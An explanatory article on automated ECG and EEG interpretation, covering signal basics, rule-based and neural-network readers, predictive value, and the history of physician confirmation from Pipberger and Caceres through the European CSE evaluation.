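# Autonomous reading and physician-responsible decision support in automated ECG and EEG interpretation

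## What ECGs and EEGs record, how computers read them, and who can be responsible

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use the ECG mainly to find rhythm disturbances and signs of a heart attack, and the EEG mainly to diagnose and classify epilepsy. Both recordings are wavy lines that somebody has to interpret. Physicians and engineers began writing programs to interpret the ECG in the late 1950s, and according to *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history of the field from the University of Glasgow, most ECG machines now on sale can offer an interpretation. Someone may then act on the computer's reading as it stands, or a clinician may first have to look at the recording and take responsibility for the result.

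### What the recordings show

For a standard 12-lead ECG, a technician attaches ten electrodes to the limbs and chest. The machine uses them to derive twelve signals, called leads, which show the same heartbeat from different directions. The recording usually lasts ten seconds. A normal beat begins with a small P wave as the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) activate. A tall, narrow QRS complex follows as the main pumping chambers (the ventricles) activate, and then a rounded T wave as they recover.

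The reader checks the rate and rhythm, the shape of the P wave, the width and shape of the QRS complex, and the intervals between the waves. The reader pays particular attention to the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, because a raised ST segment can mean a blocked coronary artery. Irregular beats without P waves suggest atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm of the atria that raises the risk of stroke.

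A ten-second ECG is too short to reliably catch an abnormal rhythm that occurs once a day. To record one, a patient wears a Holter monitor, a portable recorder with a few chest electrodes, for at least 24 hours. At 70 beats a minute, a day's recording contains about 100,000 beats. The person reading the recording looks for a few abnormal stretches, such as a long pause or a run of very fast beats, and depends on software to sort the rest.

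EEG signals are much weaker than ECG signals, so eye movements and sweat easily distort the tracing. The large slow waves of deep sleep start at about 75 microvolts (millionths of a volt), whereas a QRS complex can exceed 1,000 microvolts. *Joint ILAE and IFCN minimum standards for recording routine and sleep EEG*, by Peltola, Leitinger and colleagues, recommends 25 scalp electrodes where feasible and at least 256 samples a second. (The ILAE is the International League Against Epilepsy, and the IFCN is the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology.) Earlier guidelines recommend at least 20 minutes of good recording.

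An EEG reader begins with the background activity. A relaxed adult with closed eyes normally shows a regular rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second at the back of the head, which fades when the eyes open (Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025, *Seminar in Epileptology*). Large slow waves are among the normal patterns of sleep, but across the head of an awake adult they are a sign of widespread brain dysfunction. The reader therefore needs to know the patient's age and state to judge a wave.

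The reader then looks for epileptiform discharges, brief sharp waveforms associated with epilepsy. A spike lasts 20 to 70 thousandths of a second, a sharp wave 70 to 200. The IFCN has six criteria and recommends that a waveform meet at least four:

- It has a sharp or spiky shape.
- Its duration differs from that of the background waves.
- It is asymmetric, for instance with a steep rise and a slower fall.
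- A slow wave follows it.
- It disrupts the background activity.
- Its distribution over the scalp fits a source in the brain.

Experts still disagree about individual waveforms. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues regard calling a normal pattern abnormal as a more common and more serious problem than missing epilepsy, because the unnecessary treatment that follows may take years to undo. However, a recording without discharges is weak evidence against epilepsy, since the first routine EEG finds them in only 29% to 55% of cases. Repeat recordings raise that to about 90%.

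A routine EEG rarely records a seizure. On the tracing, a seizure is a run of discharges averaging more than 2.5 per second for at least ten seconds, or any pattern that lasts that long and clearly evolves in frequency, shape or location.

### Rules and networks

Until recently, nearly all ECG programs were rule-based. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint statement of American heart societies, divides the work into five steps.

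The machine first turns the continuous voltage into numbers, often 500 a second for the analysis, and filters out noise from breathing, muscles and the power line. Older filters that steadied the baseline by removing everything slower than half a cycle a second could also shift the ST segment, creating a false sign of a heart attack.

Next the program finds the beats. MEANS, a program from Rotterdam, locates the QRS complexes, groups those of similar shape and averages them, which reduces muscle noise, according to Welch Allyn's *MEANS Physicians Manual*. In the third step the program marks where each wave begins and ends, and in the fourth it measures heights and durations. Even these steps depend on choices made by the program's designers. For example, the manual page *12SL Wave Measurement* describes a commercial program that ignores any wave whose area falls below a set value.

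The program applies diagnostic criteria only in the fifth step. One rule might be that an R wave (the upward peak of the QRS complex) taller than 1.5 millivolts in lead aVL is a possible sign of an enlarged left ventricle. If the measurement passes the threshold, the program prints the matching statement. Some programs instead use statistics to combine many measurements into a probability for each diagnosis.

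If the program misplaces the end of a QRS complex, it will apply a valid criterion to a wrong measurement, and the error will carry through to the final reading. *Automated ECG Interpretation* recounts that around 2012 four developers ran their programs on the same 600 ECGs, and the measurements differed among all four. The study had no reference standard, meaning an agreed answer to judge a reading against, so it could not show which program was right. But it suggested that two machines could give the same patient different diagnoses.

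A cardiologist who disagrees with a statement printed by a rule-based program can trace it to a measurement and a threshold. But the program can find only what its developers wrote rules for. Developers still build such systems. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* describes one that rejects noisy recordings before it applies its rules. Its developers intend the output only to support a physician's judgment.

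A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that turns a recording into a score for each possible diagnosis. Developers train it on recordings that already have a label, such as "atrial fibrillation", rather than writing the diagnostic criteria themselves. A training procedure compares the network's scores with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many recordings. Developers then test the network on recordings not used in training, preferably from another hospital. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Schots, Pizarro and colleagues, 2025) cites a network developed on more than two million ECGs that assigns 66 different labels.

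A network learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on, so if cardiologists supplied them, it learns to agree with cardiologists. *Automated ECG Interpretation* concludes that such a system cannot inherently improve on them, but concedes that others might disagree. The network still has the advantage of consistency, because it gives the same answer to the same recording every time, while a cardiologist who rereads an ECG some weeks later may not.

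Labels can also come from outside the ECG. Developers can pair each recording with an ultrasound measurement of how strongly the heart pumps, and train the network to estimate that measurement from the ECG, which no cardiologist claims to be able to do by eye. A human reader therefore can't check the answer by looking at the tracing. Researchers have tools that highlight the parts of the waveform that most influenced a score, but these tools don't explain why those parts led to that score.

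### Who acts on the reading

The same software can serve in four different arrangements, and they differ in who acts first.

An implanted defibrillator is a common example of a closed-loop device, which reads a signal and delivers the treatment itself. It monitors the heart continuously and gives a shock when the signal meets its criteria for a lethal rhythm. Nobody reviews the reading first because the patient could die before the review was finished. Clinicians choose the patient and the settings beforehand and review the stored recordings afterwards.

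In autonomous reading, the result is also used before a clinician has checked the recording, but a person carries out the next step. A smartwatch notifies its wearer of an irregular pulse, and the wearer decides whether to call a doctor. Similarly, an ambulance crew may change its destination because the computer's ECG printout indicates a heart attack. In either case, the person who receives the result may be unable to judge whether it is correct.

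Some software alerts a clinician when it detects a possible condition. In one trial that Schots and colleagues describe, a neural network screened ECGs from 45 clinics and hospitals for weak pumping of the heart and alerted the patient's care team when the estimated risk was high. The clinician decides what to do and is responsible for that decision. But the software sends no alert for a case it misses, so it gives clinicians no reason to look at that case again.

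In the oldest arrangement, the computer's reading is a draft report. A hospital ECG machine prints its statements at the top of the tracing, and a qualified reader later reviews, corrects and signs them, a step called confirmation or over-reading. Kligfield and colleagues hold that computer-read ECGs require this step. The qualified reader sees every recording, including those the program called normal. Which errors this review catches depends on how independently that person reads, since people tend to accept a machine's wrong answer or overlook what it did not flag, which is called automation bias.

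These labels describe what people do, so a hospital can move from one arrangement to another without changing its software. The manual for the 12SL program warns that a physician must review all computer results before using them to decide treatment. If a nurse or paramedic acts on the unconfirmed report before any clinician has looked at the tracing, the reading is autonomous, regardless of the manual's warning or who later signs the report.

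### How often a positive result is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The positive predictive value is the probability that a positive result is correct, and it depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the condition is.

*Automated ECG Interpretation* gives an example. Take 10,000 people, of whom 500 have the condition, and a program with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each. It flags 400 of the 500 and misses 100. Of the 9,500 healthy people it clears 7,600 and wrongly flags 1,900. That makes 2,300 positive results, of which 400 are correct:

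400 ÷ (400 + 1,900) = 17.4%

So more than four in five positive results are wrong, from a program that is right about 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. These are realistic figures. A network that the same history cites, which predicts atrial fibrillation from ECGs with a normal rhythm, had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%. Keeping the program fixed and changing only how common the condition is gives very different results:

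| People with the condition, out of 10,000 | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 500 | 400 | 1,900 | 17.4% |
| 50 | 40 | 1,990 | 2.0% |

This is why a program that does well among a cardiologist's patients can do badly in the general population. It is also why it matters so much how the program's reading is used. If the reading is a draft report, a specialist can quickly correct a false positive. If it is an alert, a false positive may lead to an unnecessary scan. On a smartwatch, it reaches a worried person with no one to ask, and in a defibrillator it causes a painful shock the patient didn't need.

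A smartwatch notification can be far from certain to indicate atrial fibrillation even when the reported sensitivity and specificity are high. Early Apple Watches checked for atrial fibrillation with an optical pulse sensor, and an initial internal report gave sensitivity and specificity of at least 98%. In the Apple Heart Study, 0.52% of the 419,297 volunteers were notified of an irregular pulse. Among the 450 who completed follow-up monitoring, it found atrial fibrillation in 34%. The other 66% had not necessarily received false alarms, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes and a later recording can miss it.

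Many papers on neural networks report the area under the curve instead. A network produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. The area under the curve summarizes performance across all thresholds and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It is useful for comparing networks on the same patients, but a hospital can't determine from it which threshold to use or how many false positives to expect.

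### Accurate readings and better health

All of these measures need a reference standard, and the most common is expert opinion on the tracing. Suppose a patient has an enlarged left ventricle but a nearly normal ECG. A program built on cardiologists' criteria reports a normal ECG, the cardiologist agrees, and both are wrong about the patient. A statistical program trained on clinical facts might detect the enlargement but be scored as wrong because it disagrees with the cardiologist. Agreement with experts shows that a program can imitate their readings, but whether that is the right test has been disputed for decades.

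A correct reading helps the patient only if somebody acts on it, so some trials count process measures, meaning diagnoses, treatments or delays. Schots and colleagues review one trial of a network that detected severe heart attacks. The time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the artery was 82 minutes with the network and 96 without it. The 14-minute difference probably matters for heart muscle, but only 145 patients in the trial had such a heart attack, far too few to show whether the network reduced deaths.

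Other process measures are less directly tied to patient benefit. A program may lead doctors to diagnose more weak hearts, or to treat more seizures seen on the EEGs of unconscious patients. Whether patients live longer or recover better depends on whether the treatment works for them, and on what happens to the people the program flagged by mistake.

Studies of patient outcomes count deaths, strokes, seizures or disability directly. These outcomes are harder to study than diagnoses because they are rarer, take longer to appear and have many causes besides the reading. Schots and colleagues cite one such trial, of 15,965 patients, in which a network warned physicians of a high risk of death. Mortality at 90 days was 3.6% with the warnings and 4.3% without, or about seven fewer deaths per thousand patients. This result depended on both the network and the physicians, because even accurate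 warnings could save lives only if someone responded to them.

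## ECG programs intended to replace the physician reader, 1957–1975

Two groups in Washington, DC, began programming computers to read ECGs in the late 1950s. Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist, started in 1957 at the Veterans Administration, and Cesar Caceres started in 1959 at the National Institutes of Health. Both offered the computer as a substitute for at least some of the physician's reading. Rautaharju (1999) recalls in *The Birth of Automatic ECG Screening by Digital Electronic Computer* that skeptics outnumbered optimists. Doctors generally resented the claim that a machine could do work that needed their diagnostic skill.

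### Pipberger's program

The experiment that Pipberger published in 1961 had a modest aim, which was to separate normal ECGs from abnormal ones. He used three leads instead of twelve. They were orthogonal, meaning that each measured the heart's electrical force along a line at right angles to the other two, so together they followed that force in three dimensions. The computer added up the voltage in each lead (X, Y and Z) over one heartbeat. The three sums define an arrow in space called the ventricular gradient:

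G = (∫X dt, ∫Y dt, ∫Z dt)

The program printed three numbers that gave the arrow's length and direction. If they fell outside the range that held 95% of the values in a group of normal people, it labeled the ECG abnormal.

With this very simple rule, the program correctly classified 91% of 144 abnormal ECGs and 95% of 122 normal ones. Pipberger and his co-authors suggested that physicians need only read the tracings that the computer classified as abnormal. They thought technicians and the computer could together do all of the processing for large population surveys.

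Rautaharju thinks the results hardly justified the proposal. The program did worse on some conditions than its overall figure suggested, missing nearly 30% of the ECGs with an enlarged right ventricle and nearly 20% of those with an enlarged left one. Under the proposal, no physician would have read the ECGs it missed. The group also claimed that its method was at least as accurate as the 12-lead ECG, but it had used 12-lead criteria to choose the abnormal cases, so its data couldn't support the comparison. It hadn't tested the rule on new patients either. The process was also only partly automatic, because an operator had to watch the heartbeats on an oscilloscope and start digitizing at a suitable one.

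In the following years Pipberger worked with the statistician Jerry Cornfield on a program that gave each possible diagnosis a probability. Programs of this kind use Bayes' rule. For a set of measurements x and possible diagnoses D₁, D₂ and so on, the probability of diagnosis Dᵢ is

P(Dᵢ | x) = P(Dᵢ) × P(x | Dᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [P(Dⱼ) × P(x | Dⱼ)]

Here P(Dᵢ) is how common the diagnosis is among the patients tested, and P(x | Dᵢ) is how likely such measurements are in a patient who has it. Suppose a tracing is nine times as likely in a patient with an enlarged ventricle as in one with a normal heart, and these are the only two possibilities. For this tracing, the program calculates a 90% probability of an enlarged ventricle in a clinic where half the patients have one, but only 50% in a population where one person in ten does.

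The program therefore needs a realistic estimate of how common each disease is. Jenkins points out in *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring* that only a large, representative collection of patients can provide one. According to *Eyewitness to history* (2016), Pipberger set up a collaborative project to build a collection of patients whose diagnoses did not depend on the ECG.

The probabilities for all the diagnoses had to add up to 1, as if a patient could have only one of them, but patients often have two heart conditions at once. *Automated ECG Interpretation* describes how this could confuse people. Suppose the program gives a patient a 0.9 probability of an old heart attack. A year later the patient also has an enlarged ventricle, and the program assigns 0.4 to that. The probability of the old heart attack can now be at most 0.6, although the scar is still there.

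### Caceres's program

Caceres's program stayed closer to what physicians already did, applying conventional clinical criteria to the standard 12 leads. *Automation of Electrocardiographic Diagnostic Criteria* (Whiteman, Gorman and colleagues, including Caceres, 1967) presented it as a complete system for "automatic clinical evaluations". The computer accepted an ECG by telephone or from a tape, measured each lead, and condensed and combined the measurements into one or more diagnostic statements. The US Public Health Service later distributed a version called ECAN, also known as the PHS program.

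However, the program processed each lead separately because the group's equipment could digitize only one channel at a time. A small P wave that almost disappears in one lead may be obvious in another at the same instant, but a program that processes leads separately cannot compare them. Rautaharju describes a large team that spent eight years trying to find the waves in single leads and never entirely succeeded. Pipberger's use of three simultaneous leads made the task much easier.

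Physicians nevertheless preferred the twelve leads. According to Jenkins, 12-lead systems accounted for 95% of computer-assisted ECGs by the early 1980s and 3-lead systems for less than 4%, although studies had found neither set clearly more accurate. She attributes the difference to physicians' familiarity with the twelve leads. That familiarity mattered largely because computers had not replaced the physician reader.

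How often did the computer and the physician agree? Caceres and Hochberg (1970), in *Performance of the computer and physician in the analysis of the electrocardiogram*, analyzed 293 computer-processed ECGs. A secondhand summary by Alpha Architect (2013), an investment firm, puts agreement at only 58% of the technically good recordings. It divides the remaining 42% as follows:

| Reason for the disagreement | Share of good recordings |
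|---|---|
| The physician was wrong | 13% |
| The two used different criteria, with no settled standard | 13% |
| The program's criteria were imprecise | 10% |
| The computer made some other error | 6% |

On this count the physician was at fault in 13% of the recordings and the computer in 16%, so neither was clearly the better reader. But Caceres was assessing his own program. Leaving out the poor recordings also helped the computer, since programs easily misread recordings with noise or badly placed electrodes, which are common in an ordinary hospital.

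### A saving that required the physician to leave

By 1971 the federal government was paying for computer ECG services in several parts of the United States through the Regional Medical Programs, a grant scheme covering heart disease, cancer, stroke and kidney disease. At the advisory council's request, the scheme's staff examined whether the services had been useful.

Gimbel, Dunning and Farrell (1971), in *Computer Assisted EKG Analysis and the Regional Medical Programs*, put the cost of a conventional ECG at about $15 and the projected cost of a computerized one at $2.50. They cited an estimate that a computer had to read 100,000 ECGs a year to be as cheap as possible. At that volume, the difference would come to $1.25 million a year. But the $2.50 projection depended on a service attracting enough ECGs and producing readings so reliable that physicians no longer needed to supervise them,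 and no service met these conditions in 1971.

The comparison also favored the computer more than it appeared to. In a second report five months later, the Regional Medical Programs Service (1972), the agency that ran the scheme, noted that fees for a conventional ECG ranged from a few dollars to more than thirty and did not necessarily reflect what the ECG cost to produce. It estimated that recording, transmitting, processing and printing a computerized ECG cost $5.00 to $7.50, excluding physician review. If a cardiologist then charged the customary fee for checking the result, the computer would make the ECG more expensive. Some university centers provided a checked reading for $4.50 to $6.50, but they had research funding, and their cardiologists received only a small part of the charge.

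The error rates made it unlikely that computers could replace cardiologists. Gimbel and colleagues cited studies with 2% to 20% false positives and 3% to 5% false negatives. Computers and physicians disagreed about roughly 20% of ECGs, mostly because the computer flagged a normal tracing as abnormal or named the wrong abnormality. The computer saved physicians little time as long as they had to evaluate each reading. Its automatic measurement of intervals also helped little at institutions where technicians already did the measuring.

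The services also could not find enough ECGs to read. In the most ambitious project, in Missouri, fifteen recording units sent ECGs over ordinary telephone lines to a computer in Columbia. The sites included several community hospitals, a private clinic, a prison and the office of a single general practitioner. The service needed 50,000 ECGs a year to support itself but was recording only 12,000.

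In Florida, ten hospitals sent in 31,000 ECGs during the project's second year, but only one agreed to pay for the service. It would pay $3.50 per ECG, although $7.50 was more realistic according to the application. The Memphis project planned to extend routine readings to the surrounding region, but met resistance from local doctors and turned to monitoring heart rhythms in coronary care units instead. Reviewers admired the engineering of the Salt Lake City project, but the hospitals it served already had cardiologists who could read ECGs.

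These results exposed a problem for small rural hospitals with no cardiologist, where the case for automation was strongest. These hospitals recorded far too few ECGs to pay for a computer, so they could only share one with many other hospitals, over telephone lines that added noise to the signal.

Gimbel and Farrell presented their findings to the National Advisory Council on Regional Medical Programs in August 1971. The council's *Minutes of the Twenty-fourth Meeting* (1971) record their conclusion that the computer was an effective screening tool but could not replace the cardiologist for definitive diagnosis. The minutes also give a more optimistic figure than the written report, with computers making less than 1% error in separating normal from abnormal ECGs.

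### The exception for normal tracings

In November 1971 the Regional Medical Programs Service called a panel of experts to discuss the findings. Pipberger and Caceres took part, as did Ralph Smith, who directed the ECG laboratory at the Mayo Clinic, and a representative of the manufacturer Hewlett-Packard. The agenda included two questions, whether physician validation could be eliminated and whether the panelists accepted computer readings without further verification in their own practice.

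The report that followed in January 1972 drew on this discussion. It concluded that a human had to validate all computer-read ECGs, with one exception. When the computer was used only to screen a large population for abnormal ECGs, the tracings it classified as normal appeared to need no further check.

The Service estimated that about 85% of computer readings in ordinary hospital work needed no correction. Agreement was about 90% on wave shapes but only 75% to 80% on rhythm, and enough of the remaining disagreements were major to rule out an unsupervised computer. The Service also estimated that skilled readers reproduced a diagnosis only about 80% of the time, so some of the disagreements must have been the physician's error. But automation bias may have raised the 85% figure, because the readers reviewed the computer's statement and decided whether to change it.

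The exception for screening rested on the claim that false negatives made up less than 1%, but the Service did not say what this was a percentage of. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have abnormal ECGs. It would wrongly clear five people if it missed 1% of the abnormal ECGs, but 100 if its misses amounted to 1% of all the ECGs, or one in five of those with abnormal ECGs.

One could also mean the share of normal readings that are wrong, which can be very low even for a mediocre program. Pipberger's rule from 1961 would miss 45 of the 500 abnormal ECGs and correctly clear 9,025 of the 9,500 normal ones, so only 0.5% of its 9,070 normal readings would be wrong. In a hospital where half the ECGs are abnormal, the same rule would miss 450 of 5,000 abnormal ECGs, and almost 9% of its normal readings would be wrong. The exception could make sense in screening, where most people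 are healthy, and still be dangerous in a hospital.

Other figures from the period are ambiguous in the same way. *Computer diagnosis of cardiac rhythm* describes the system at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where Leon Pordy, a member of the federal panel, was a cardiologist. The paper gives an accuracy of "well over 99 per cent" in screening normals but just over 80% for rhythm diagnosis in hospitals. If accuracy means the share of all readings that are correct, a program can easily score highly among healthy people. In the example above, a program that called everybody normal would be 95% accurate.

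The number of tracings physicians had to read depended heavily on this number. The Service accepted that up to 20% of positive findings in screening might be false, depending on how strict the criteria were, because a physician would catch these. For example, if the program wrongly flagged 20% of the 9,500 people with normal ECGs, physicians would have about 2,400 tracings to read, including nearly all of the 500 abnormal ones, and could ignore the other 7,600. If they also had to check the tracings the program called normal, they would have to read all 10,000.

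Under this arrangement, missed abnormalities would also come to light only if the patient fell ill or had another ECG. Testing the claim required a study in which experts reread tracings that a computer had called normal, and researchers later carried out such studies.

Even in hospitals, the Service thought tracings the program classified as normal needed "no more than casual verification". Such verification may offer little protection against automation bias.

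The Service still saw good reasons to use computers to assist the physician. A cardiologist who read mostly abnormal ECGs might need only half the time with the computer's help. The computer would not get tired, and it could remind the reader of a diagnosis he might otherwise overlook. The Service believed that the physician and the computer together produced a better reading than either alone, though it offered no figures for this.

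Some companies were already selling computer readings that no physician had checked. The Service considered such readings unacceptable on medical and legal grounds. It recommended that any system it supported have an experienced reader available around the clock to validate each ECG.

Whether a fully automatic system would ever be possible remained in dispute. Caceres (1973), *The case against electrocardiographic automation*, compared automation with the ECG itself, which researchers discovered in 1887 but physicians did not widely use until the 1920s and 1930s, and asked whether automation faced a similar delay. Such a delay would explain why hospitals were slow to buy a good program, but hospitals also had a sound reason to wait, because the programs made errors in rhythm diagnosis.

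### Two readings of one recording

Physicians disagree with one another, which makes it hard to judge a program by its agreement with them. In 1974 James Bailey and colleagues at the National Institutes of Health published tests that partly avoided this problem. They examined an experimental IBM program, a version of the PHS program and a program from the Mayo Clinic.

One of their methods was to split a single recording into two and have the program read both. For example, taking alternate samples from a digital recording produces two tracings of the same heartbeats, a few thousandths of a second apart. They would look the same to a physician, and a sound program should give them the same diagnosis. If the diagnoses differ, at least one is wrong or arbitrary, so the method can reveal a fault in the program without a reference standard.

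Programs with sharp thresholds are particularly likely to fail this test. Suppose a rule reports an enlarged ventricle when a wave is taller than 1.5 millivolts. If the program measures 1.49 in one half of the recording and 1.51 in the other, it classifies the same patient as normal from the first half and abnormal from the second.

Bailey's group also distinguished programming errors from differences over criteria. A cardiologist who requires a taller wave than the program's designers did before diagnosing an enlarged ventricle will disagree with some of the program's diagnoses even when it works as intended. A mistake in measuring the wave, or in the logic that follows, is a technical fault that a programmer can correct. Splitting the recording reveals some of these faults, but not all, since a program can make the same mistake twice. To rely on a program's diagnosis, a physician still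 needed evidence about the patient from outside the ECG. The European comparison of programs that began later in the decade collected such evidence on a large scale.

### Technicians as readers

The federal reports mostly treated the question as a choice between the computer alone and a physician who checked it. At the Mayo Clinic, ECG technicians instead came to over-read the computer's reports independently. Technicians cost less than cardiologists, and their review could save physician time while keeping the computer supervised. As long as the technicians also checked the normal tracings, this arrangement did not rely on the claim about false negatives.

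ECG technicians can notice many of the things that confused early programs. They know what a loose electrode or a trembling patient does to a tracing, and with training they can see a small P wave that the computer has missed. They still need a physician to decide what an abnormality means for a particular patient.

A program from 1966 had reversed this division of work. Technicians measured the waves by hand and punched the results onto cards, and the computer supplied the diagnosis. Jenkins reports that the cardiologist who reviewed the computer's diagnoses disagreed on only 19 of 4,469 ECGs. That is 99.6% agreement, compared with 85% in the federal report. The cardiologist saw the computer's answer first, which probably raised the figure. But the technicians had also found and measured the waves, the step at which early programs most often failed.

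## Computer reports at the bedside and the rule of physician confirmation, 1976–2009

In the 1970s most hospitals that wanted a computer reading had to send the ECG to a computer elsewhere. Jenkins describes the two usual methods, magnetic tape and the telephone. Noise on telephone lines would have affected a digital signal less, but digital signals took too long to send. One second of a three-channel recording, at 500 samples a second per channel and 12 bits a sample, came to 18,000 bits, which took 7.5 seconds to send over a common connection of 2,400 bits a second.

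The University Hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, sent tapes to a company in Brussels, which returned printouts. *Evaluation of a Computer Programme for Interpretation of 12-lead Electrocardiograms* (Landelius and Nordgren, 1979) reports that experienced readers essentially agreed with the computer on 83.5% of 493 ECGs, close to the 85% that the American federal agency had estimated in 1972.

While the computer was away from the bedside, the service that ran it could have a cardiologist check each reading before sending it back, and some university centers did. Once manufacturers built the program into the ECG machine, the reading appeared at the bedside immediately, so any check had to come afterward.

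### The program moves into the cart

The microprocessor, a computer's processing unit on a single chip, made computer reports at the bedside possible. In Washington, Kyle, Klingeman and colleagues, including Pipberger, described a mobile, self-contained machine in *A New Microcomputer-Based ECG Analysis System* (1983). The machine ran the Veterans Administration's statistical program and finished its analysis within minutes. In Glasgow, an engineer built an electrocardiograph that itself digitized the signal.

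The first interpretive carts were about the size of a washing machine. *Automated ECG Interpretation* describes an advertisement that promoted a reading within minutes. A junior doctor working at night with no cardiologist in the building might well wait for that reading, but the paper calls its speed a poor selling point because no cardiologist would stand at the bedside waiting for a second opinion.

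Many manufacturers took a program written for a central computer and ran it from floppy disks in the cart. According to Kors's 1992 Rotterdam thesis, *Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation*, these carts printed the analysis one to three minutes after the recording ended. Like the central systems, they did not check the signal while the technician was recording it. Kors and his colleagues wanted the cart to detect a poor signal while the electrodes were still on the patient, so that the technician could correct the fault and hospitals would repeat fewer recordings.

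The cart could also cover its cost without the tens of thousands of ECGs a year that the telephone services of 1971 had needed. *Computerized Electrocardiogram Interpretations*, a 1987 guide for family physicians by Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, put the price of an interpretive cart at $10,000 to $12,000 and an ordinary three-channel recorder at $5,000 to $7,000. A clinic that used the cart for 5,000 ECGs would therefore pay about a dollar extra for each reading. A hospital could afford the cart and still pay the physician.

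Grauer and his co-authors cite an estimate that computers processed 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs recorded in the United States in 1983. By 2018, the number of computer readings had passed 100 million a year, according to Smulyan's *The Computerized ECG*.

If a technician records an ECG at two in the morning, the doctor on the ward sees the computer's report a few minutes later, but may have only that unconfirmed report until a cardiologist signs it the next day.

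Kors counted this availability among the main advantages of computer readings, particularly in rural areas and general practice. But he said the readings first had to be proven good enough for places without a cardiologist.

### 1,220 patients with independent diagnoses

The largest effort to evaluate ECG programs began in 1974, when Peter Macfarlane of the University of Glasgow spent a month visiting laboratories in Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Germany that were working on them. He returned with suggestions for collaboration, and the European Economic Community then funded a joint project called Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography (CSE). Jos Willems, who had worked in Pipberger's laboratory, led it from 1976. The group set standards for measuring the waves and then tested the programs' diagnoses.

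*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) compared the ECG readings of nine programs and eight cardiologists with diagnoses that doctors had established without using the ECG. Of the 1,220 people whose ECGs were read, 382 were controls without heart disease, 291 had an enlargement of one or both ventricles, 516 had had a heart attack, and 31 had both conditions. The table gives the median result for the programs and for the cardiologists.

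| Share read correctly | Nine programs | Eight cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Enlarged right ventricle | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Heart attack in the front wall | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Heart attack in the lower wall | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| All ECGs (total accuracy) | 69.7% | 76.3% |

The cardiologists did better on every line. At these rates, a program misses 41 of every 100 heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart, and a cardiologist misses 28. Even the cardiologists missed many cases, because many diseased hearts produce a nearly normal ECG.

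The programs behind these medians differed widely. They correctly cleared between 86.3% and 97.1% of the controls, while the cardiologists cleared between 92.7% and 97.6%. How far a ward could trust an unconfirmed report therefore depended on which machine the hospital had bought. *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* (Corabian, 2002), a review for the Canadian province of Alberta, reports these figures and also compares the best program overall with an average cardiologist. The program recognized more heart attacks (82.1% against 79.1%) and more enlarged ventricles (67.0% against 59.9%), but cleared fewer of the controls (91.5% against 94%).

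The study did not test rhythm diagnosis, where earlier evaluations had found the programs weakest, and it excluded poor-quality recordings and patients with major conduction defects. Most of the patients had only one disease. The cardiologists also knew the makeup of the collection, which could have influenced their guesses in doubtful cases.

More than two thirds of the people in the study had heart disease, so total accuracy is a poor guide to performance in a clinic where most people are healthy. The first line of the table matters most there. Among 10,000 healthy people, the median program would wrongly flag 870 and the median cardiologist 400.

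None of the nine programs is still sold in the form tested, according to *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*. But manufacturers often still use the 1,220 ECGs to test new software.

### An enlarged ventricle on a normal-looking ECG

Seven of the nine programs used rules and two used statistics. The median total accuracy was 69.3% for the rule-based programs and 76.6% for the statistical ones, which were as accurate as the cardiologists. However, this ranking depended on what counted as a correct answer. When the investigators scored the programs against the combined opinion of the eight cardiologists, the rule-based programs agreed with it more than the statistical ones did.

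For example, a doctor in the 1980s might diagnose an enlarged left ventricle from a history of high blood pressure and a heart that looked too wide on a chest X-ray. If the patient's R wave in lead aVL is 1.3 millivolts, a rule-based program with a threshold of 1.5 millivolts reports a normal ECG, and a cardiologist who uses the same threshold agrees.

A statistical program has no such threshold. Its developers gave it ECGs from patients whose ventricles doctors had assessed by other means, and it calculated which combinations of measurements were more common among the enlarged ones. An R wave of 1.3 millivolts, a slightly wide QRS complex and a slightly flat T wave may each be within normal limits, yet occur together mostly in patients with enlarged ventricles. In that case the program reports an enlarged ventricle. The two standards then give opposite scores:

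| Program | Reading | Against the clinical facts | Against the cardiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Normal | Wrong | Right |
| Statistical | Enlarged ventricle | Right | Wrong |

Since the early 1970s, experts had recommended clinical evidence as the standard for diagnoses such as an enlarged ventricle, which a patient either has or doesn't have. But that evidence can be wrong. A chest X-ray gives only a rough idea of the thickness of the heart muscle. Even an autopsy can mislead, according to Grauer and colleagues, because the muscle loses its tone after death and the thickness of the wall changes.

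The CSE study may also have overstated how well the statistical programs perform. These programs choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, and the study included only people who belonged to one of seven categories. Like Pipberger's program, they depend on an estimate of how common each disease is, so someone has to adjust them for each setting.

Many ECG diagnoses cannot be checked against evidence outside the ECG. Experts came to divide ECG statements into three types, a scheme that Kors traces to a 1978 task force report. Type A statements report conditions that doctors can confirm with other tests, such as heart attacks and enlarged ventricles. Type B statements report disturbances of rhythm and conduction, for which the ECG itself is the evidence. Type C statements only describe the tracing, for example by noting an unusual T wave. To check type B and C statements, a program's developers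 can do little except ask cardiologists.

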